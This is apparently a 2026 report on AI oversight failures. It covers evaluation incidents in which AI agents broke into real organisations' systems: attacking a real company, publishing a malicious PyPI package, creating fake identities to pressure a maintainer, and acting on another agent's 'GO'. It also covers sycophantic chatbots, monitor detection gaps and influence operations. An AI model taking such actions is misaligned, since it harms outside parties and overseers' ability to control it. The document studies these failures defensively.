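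Reasoning monitors must now run during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If both targets are met, a severe alert leads to a pause within about an hour, which would have been fast enough to interrupt an attack that took up to 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. OpenAI is also working on ways to end a run automatically if nobody responds.

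OpenAI is also writing rules on when staff must escalate signs of misalignment, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Of the changes, these address the failures of May and July most directly, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check because they depend on what people do under pressure.

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders in training that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also training agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. In July, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

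OpenAI's review of past runs found more cases. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some cases involved bypassed access controls or exposed credentials. Others involved what OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's websites that someone then has to clean up. OpenAI also found that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services before the new safeguards were in place. The Hugging Face intrusion remained the most severe case it had identified.

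## Anthropic's 2026 incidents in test environments

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of these runs affected the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

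In each run, Claude's task was to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a flag. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that would be Claude's failure rate only if Claude had had the same open connection and the same reasons to use it in every run.

### An open connection that nobody checked

Irregular, an outside company that creates and helps run security tests, built the environments for the exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Irregular's environment did have access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection until the July review.

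Neumann and Singh's point that each party sees only the components it manages applies here. Anthropic knew what the prompt said, and Irregular ran the network. Either company could have found the mismatch between the two by trying to load an outside web page from inside the environment before the first run. Anthropic also lists other checks either company could have made, such as watching the logs during the runs or reading more of the transcripts and network records afterwards.

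Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. This is a sensible way to get them done, but it doesn't settle how two companies should divide such duties. The public account of the cause also comes mostly from Anthropic. Irregular told Axios only that its own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's openness (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

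The mistaken prompt was probably worse than no statement, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. As in OpenAI's tests, the models had received safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring used with the public versions. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to exploit an unknown flaw to get online.

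### How the three models responded to real targets

Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name was nearly the same as a real company's. When it couldn't get the flag, it found the real company's website and attacked that instead, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

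Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. This limited the damage, but Claude had no control over who installed the package.

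The third model, an internal research model, was assigned a target that shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for a replacement, the model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise.

Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models and the research model was the newest. Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence.

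Later experiments showed the caution was justified. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it had stopped, letting it take up to ten further actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but its good decision in the original run may have been largely luck.

### Security work that left out evaluations

In early April, before the review, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. According to Anthropic, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and had been building up its monitoring of internal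 coding agents.

These were reasonable priorities. Anthropic considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and it was using more autonomous agents than its older controls could handle. But on 31 August it conceded that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties. A model with its hacking safeguards switched off was working in a contractor's environment that allowed outgoing traffic, while Anthropic was blocking such traffic on its own clusters.

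Anthropic partly explains the incidents by noting that a test network containing only fictional companies can look low-risk because it holds nothing worth stealing. That reasoning covers what an intruder could take from the test, but not what the agent inside could do to people outside it. Anthropic also says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, which means even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented them.

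The case meets the tests for misplaced oversight. Anthropic had invested heavily in other parts of the system, and it could easily have obtained the information it lacked. Its prompt shows that it knew internet access mattered. In its defence, the break-ins happened before OpenAI's disclosure gave the industry a prominent public example. Trusting a contractor's setup is also a very common mistake for an engineer to make.

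### What reading a sample would have found

Anthropic did monitor some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A simple calculation shows how easily a sample can miss rare events. Suppose there are six bad runs and reviewers read a random share *f* of all transcripts. They miss any given bad run with probability 1 − *f*, so they miss all six with probability (1 − *f*)⁶. Therefore

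chance of reading at least one bad run = 1 − (1 − *f*)⁶

Finding one bad run would have been enough to raise the alarm. To notify every victim, however, reviewers would have needed to find at least one of the four runs against the first company and the single run against each of the other two. The chance of this is (1 − (1 − *f*)⁴) × *f*².

| Share of transcripts read | Chance of reading at least one of the six runs | Chance of reading a run from each of the three incidents |
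|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.0004% |
| 10% | 47% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 98% | 23% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 81% |

The calculation assumes that a reviewer recognises every bad run. If reviewers recognise only half of those they read, the chance of finding one in a 10% sample falls from 47% to 26%. Some incidents can also be much harder to recognise than others. In September, Anthropic tested one of its internal-work monitors on the transcripts. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

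The sample must also come from a complete collection. The July search covered 141,006 transcripts but left out a batch from environments that turned out to have internet access. In August, while gathering material for outside investigators, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that batch, bringing the total to seven runs. The incident was from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers would not have found it even if they had read every transcript in the original search.

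Reviewers can select transcripts by targeted search instead of at random. Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million matches, about 2% of the total. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Reviewing transcripts after a run ends cannot prevent harm to the first victim, even if the review catches everything. The incident runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the internet at around its 30th action and published its package at around its 1,400th, so a live alarm for outside connections would probably have given staff several hours to intervene.

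### The change in diagnosis

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents more to the scaffold and the way the tests were run than to the model's alignment. Claude had been given false information, and in its written reasoning it repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. At the end of August, the company still described a failure of operational security but added two problems with the models, recklessness and motivated reasoning (which it later called biased reasoning). In its fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew part of its original argument and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

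The evidence against Mythos 5 was the strongest. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently once it was committed to a plan.

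Anthropic also edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to settle on the PyPI plan, and let the model continue from there. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. The model dropped the original plan in every replay only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

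These replays are limited because they begin partway through a run, when the model has already begun a course of action, and because another Claude model invents some of the responses. Anthropic also tried to examine the model's internal state, but found only weak evidence of doubts it didn't write down. The replays are still better evidence than the model's own account, because they measure what it does when the facts change.

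Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. But when Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the real site fell from 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A clear statement of scope in the original prompt might therefore have prevented the most damaging incident.

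Such a statement would have been less reliable with Mythos 5. In one set of replays, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. In a run of nearly 1,900 actions, an instruction at the top of the prompt would come long before most of the actions.

A training decision may be part of the explanation. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable and some weak evidence suggested that the tasks made a model lazy. Anthropic now believes that removing these tasks was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned than later models. However, it has not found a single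 root cause of the biased reasoning.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise with no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The software running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The models also took such actions only after describing the situation as fake in some way, which was true this time. The difference between the models is more informative than the rates.

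The January incident shows that faults in a model and its environment can be closely connected. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's scaffold. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information. A working exit might have prevented the break-in. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to quit a broken task, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target. OpenAI's agents had also lacked such an exit.

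METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. A narrower METR review appeared in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August risk report from that document alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. The review is not an independent check on the account of the incidents.

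### Why a sealed environment is not enough

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Putting all the effort into isolation now would repeat the original error with a different part of the system, because isolation protects outsiders only during the test. The same model may later work for people who have good reasons to give it internet access.

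The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in a test that was not meant to have such isolation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute gave agents internet access so they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. The institute had also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

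Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people's vigilance.

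Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) went wrong. Both shares are far higher than the one in 23,500 from Anthropic's review, which is therefore a poor guide to behaviour when the internet is open and the task is hard. But the 21% doesn't come from independent runs, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

UK AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, as intended, and no agent tried to break out. But there was no comparable limit on what agents could do to the public. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Its general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed for the evaluation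 might have caught the activity up to three days earlier.

Some of the prompts were also faulty and led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test at UK AISI and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Anthropic's first diagnosis had given too much weight to such reasoning.

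UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and that alignment failures also contributed to the incident. Better isolation would have contained Mythos 5 in July whatever its faults. Better training might also help outside test environments, for example at a company that gives the model a real email account.

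iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour. METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### New rules for outside evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

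- The test runs in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model. Evaluators verify this before every evaluation.
- Evaluators look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
- They confirm that someone could in principle solve the task.
- The prompt states which targets, actions and networks are within bounds.
- A live monitor knows those bounds, alerts a person if the model crosses them, and ends the run.

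The rules also cover wording. Prompts should use the instruction "You should not access the internet" rather than the claim "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network and leaves it open, the claim becomes false and misleads the model, while the instruction still applies.

The requirement to verify the sandbox addresses the cause of the July incidents most directly, but Anthropic still has to trust partners to do the check they promised, as it had already trusted Irregular's environment. The rule would protect better if Anthropic received the result of each check before giving the partner access to the model, because a missing result would then stop the test.

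For tests that need internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was no longer standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests by October. However, a test without internet access may underestimate what the model could do for a criminal with full internet access.

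## Harm that appears only across many replies

In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, a reviewer who opened the right transcript could identify the action that did the damage. Other harm may build up across one long conversation, thousands of users who each get a slightly bad answer, or several accounts controlled by the same group. A reviewer who checks replies one at a time can approve them all and miss this harm, because no single action caused it.

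### A slight flaw in 50,000 conversations a day

Suppose the payroll company also runs a chatbot for its customers' employees, and 50,000 people a day ask it about their pay. The chatbot is a little too agreeable and tends to say yes when someone writes, "my overtime looks low, but it's probably right, isn't it?" The payslip usually is right, so most of these answers are correct. A reviewer can't spot the wrong ones, because the conversation doesn't include the hours the person worked.

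Suppose 1% of the people who ask would lose some overtime pay even without the chatbot, because they never follow up, and the chatbot raises this to 1.2%. The extra 0.2% is 100 people a day. If each loses $40, together they lose $4,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a year, and hardly any will complain.

The company could find the flaw by giving half of these people the chatbot and the other half an ordinary help page, then checking whose overtime went unpaid. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

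*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. With groups of this size, the company has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Here *p* is 0.011 and *d* is 0.002, so *n* is about 43,500. The company would have enough people within two days, although no reviewer could read that many conversations in the time. But the comparison works only if the company checks the payslips. If it just asks people whether they liked the answer, the agreeable chatbot will probably win.

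### Safeguards in long conversations

A long conversation carries more risk than a short one even if the safeguards work equally well throughout. If one in 1,000 replies to a person in distress is seriously harmful, the chance that a conversation of *n* replies contains at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1% for 10 replies and 39% for 500.

Safeguards can also weaken during a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged this on 26 August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement prompted by cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It said that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A test that sends one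 message and grades one reply would record only the correct response.

OpenAI gave no rates in that statement but later published some for GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the score for responses about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, and the score for handling emotional dependency rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI also put the model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%.

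In May 2026 OpenAI turned to risks that become clear only gradually, sometimes over separate chats. A question that seems ordinary today may mean something else if the same person described a wish to hurt someone last week. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

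OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations. Within a single long conversation, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the rate for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

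The company left out the starting rates, but a rate that rose by half must have started at two thirds or lower, since it can't exceed 100%. Before the update, the model therefore gave the intended response in at most about 67% of the long test conversations on suicide and self-harm (or 50%, if OpenAI meant percentage points). This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of over 95% unless the 2026 tests were much harder, which they probably were, since OpenAI designed them around challenging cases. Neither number is a failure rate for ordinary use, but they suggest that a single reliability score for "long conversations" means little without a description of the conversations.

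### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that OpenAI misled consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, which they say can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties.

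These suits followed two others earlier in the year. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against the company behind Character.AI as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June on claims including product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). California has also sued OpenAI, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about the attack on Hugging Face.

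One case in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) illustrates harm that accumulates. Over several weeks, Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern cryptography. According to the complaint, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. Some of the quoted messages should have failed any review, including one telling Brooks that a national security agency was probably watching him. But a reviewer might have let many of the others through as friendly encouragement, and if the account is accurate, that encouragement kept a false belief going for weeks.

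The states still have to prove their allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged part of what they describe, namely that safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that it once released a model that was too eager to please. It has not accepted that it built ChatGPT to hold people's attention, and wrote in August 2025 that holding attention is not its goal. The courts also have to decide whether ChatGPT caused particular deaths or acts of violence.

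The suits may also describe an older product. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

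### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The overly agreeable model was an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's later review of its mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

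OpenAI had tested the update on standard sets of questions about subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions about suicide or health. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the update seemed to like it.

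The doubts came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI has talk with each model at length before launch. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests that decided on a release measured it, even though OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers than to a few people's impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

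The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but the combination failed, much as in the older engineering accidents. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a further reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The choice of ratings probably also made the problem harder to detect. OpenAI used people's approval of single answers to help train the model, then used people's approval of the new version to help decide to release it. If users tend to approve of flattery, both measures will be wrong in the same direction, which is close to a common cause failure. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions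 with ChatGPT change over time. The payroll company would make the same mistake if it asked employees whether they liked the chatbot's answers without checking their payslips.

Monitoring after the launch worked better. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

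OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and promised to publish known limitations even for small updates. The commitment to act on impressions addresses the April decision most directly, but it will be hard to keep because a tester's unease is easy to argue with when the metrics are all favourable.

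The episode only partly fits the definition of misplaced oversight. It fits in that OpenAI had put substantial effort into testing, and the problem was foreseeable, since its own staff had discussed it. It fits less well because the review describes safety concerns without counting anyone who came to harm, and because the fault was in the model, which OpenAI was already testing and replaced to fix the problem. OpenAI did not monitor aggregate use. Its tests covered single answers and first reactions, but the danger was the effect of constant agreement on people over weeks.

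In its complaint, Florida instead calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to draw people into longer conversations. The evidence in OpenAI's review makes an accident more likely for this update, because the company withdrew the model within days. But a milder form of the same tendency may have helped keep people talking to ChatGPT at other times.

### Influence campaigns and groups of accounts

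People can spread misuse across requests that each look harmless, so a provider may have to review a whole account, or several together, to recognise it. The same is true when someone copies a model by collecting large numbers of its answers.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI described two influence campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and said it had banned the accounts behind them. The Russian campaign ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the campaign recruited people in the region who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was these recruits' own research. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of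 it seemed intended to affect politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

The Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and used nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). It also posted comments on a large scale.

The Russian operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents, but NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that their accounts appeared to use it mostly for writing reports to unnamed superiors. A request to tidy up a progress report is harmless on its own, and a filter that blocked such requests would also block ordinary office work. But together, the reports gave OpenAI an account of what the operators were doing and what they thought they had achieved. The operators in the two campaigns claimed that news outlets had picked up their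 false stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. OpenAI investigated these claims and found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

OpenAI caught these campaigns by watching accounts, so they are not cases of misplaced oversight. They still show how much of a campaign can lie outside the model. Banning the accounts took away the operators' writing assistant, but it could not retract the published articles or close the research centre. The centre, whose unwitting employees did honest research, resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a propagandist who needs only accurate text from a model and adds the deception elsewhere.

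OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that when the company finds a serious enough violation, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. OpenAI can't act against accounts the user has at other companies.

### What each kind of observation can show

When Weidinger and colleagues counted published evaluations for Google DeepMind in 2023, few looked at this kind of harm. Staufer and colleagues' 2026 index counts agents rather than evaluations, so it can't show whether that has changed. But the gaps they found in usage monitoring suggest that aggregate use still got limited attention.

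Reading whole conversations is the most direct way to find safeguards that weaken over time. A reviewer, or a model acting as one, starts at the first message and reads each reply in light of what came before. When reviewing whole accounts, the reviewer also reads separate chats and looks for links between users. Both methods work better when a company reads more and keeps records longer, but the main objection to them is that they involve so much reading and record-keeping.

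The objection gets stronger with scale. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot each week and one in 10,000 of them, or 50,000 people, is in danger. If a monitor recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, it will flag 45,000 people in danger and about 5 million who are not, so more than 99% of its alerts will be false. If staff checked every alert, they would read the private conversations of about 5 million people a week who had done nothing to warrant it. If they didn't, the chatbot would have to act on alerts that are nearly always wrong, so it could only do something mild, such as mention a helpline.

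In August 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and that it might refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's 2026 safety summaries record less than a full archive of chats would, but they can contain mistakes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave them an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary wrongly records a threat, the user may get guarded answers for a while without knowing why.

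Some effects don't appear in transcripts, such as whether people who talk to a chatbot every day see less of their friends. Surveys can measure these effects, but it is hard to tell what caused them. The Florida Attorney General cites a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab in which participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. A developer is in a better position to find out, because it can randomly assign users to two versions of a model and survey both groups a month later. That would be an A/B test like the one in April 2025, but it would measure a different outcome.

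Incident reports, including complaints, news stories and court filings, can reveal harm that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Reports from users and families can draw attention to such a change before any evaluation exists. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often chatbots cause harm, because among hundreds of millions of users, some would have harmed themselves in any given week even if they had never used ChatGPT. The full transcript of a case can provide better evidence of what the chatbot contributed, although it is still hard to know what the person would have done otherwise.

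A developer also sees only what people do on its own services. Someone in distress may talk to chatbots from two companies, and a propagandist can move to another provider after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, "A2Z", that OpenAI had shut down. Anthropic later exposed another on its own service. The same actor was behind both, but OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published a detailed report. Sharing more detail like this would help companies find such groups sooner, but it would also send information about users, including those flagged by mistake, to companies they never chose to deal with.

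## Model weights and training compute as objects of security and law

After the GPT-4o update went wrong, OpenAI could replace it within days because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. A developer can't do that with stolen weights. The thief can copy the file any number of times, and the developer can neither recall the copies nor see how people use them. The developer's classifiers and monitors run on its own servers, so they don't cover the copies. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests comes with the weights, but anyone who has them can weaken those refusals with further training.

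Developers guard model weights very closely, but lawmakers have mostly used the amount of training compute to decide which models need special rules.

### Security levels for weights

A 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, sets out the case for guarding model weights. Weights result from large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, so anyone who steals them gets the benefit of all that work at once. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, could carry out each one.

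The report also defines five security levels. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can withstand crime syndicates or insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3. Companies don't publish their levels, so outsiders can't easily check this guess.

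Developers have since linked security to what a model can do. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies METR first studied in 2024 all used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Thresholds can lead to measures such as Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which the company activated in May 2025. The standard aims to stop most attackers, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders.

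One of the ASL-3 measures limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights, which makes copying them slow because the files are large. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes a second, copying them would take more than two days, which gives staff time to notice. The limit covers only those computers, so it would not have prevented the 2026 incidents in the test environments that Irregular built for Anthropic.

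A model could also steal its own weights, and *Securing AI from exfiltration* includes this among the threats, along with theft by people. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed that a developer's own models can break into its systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure, much the same access that someone stealing weights would want.

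Weight security doesn't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the leading Chinese models that outsiders know about are open, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*. If an open model has the same dangerous ability as a closed one, guarding the closed one does little to keep that ability from attackers, so weight security is most useful while closed models are ahead of open ones.

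### Copying ability through a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). A company that wanted a better coding model could send a million programming tasks to a competitor's model, collect the answers, and train its own model to produce similar ones. It wouldn't need access to the competitor's weights. The student could gain much of the teacher's ability on the kinds of task the company chose, though it wouldn't be an exact copy.

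Distillation is also a normal way to make models cheaper, and developers regularly do it with their own. The dispute is about doing it to someone else's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of this:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
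| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

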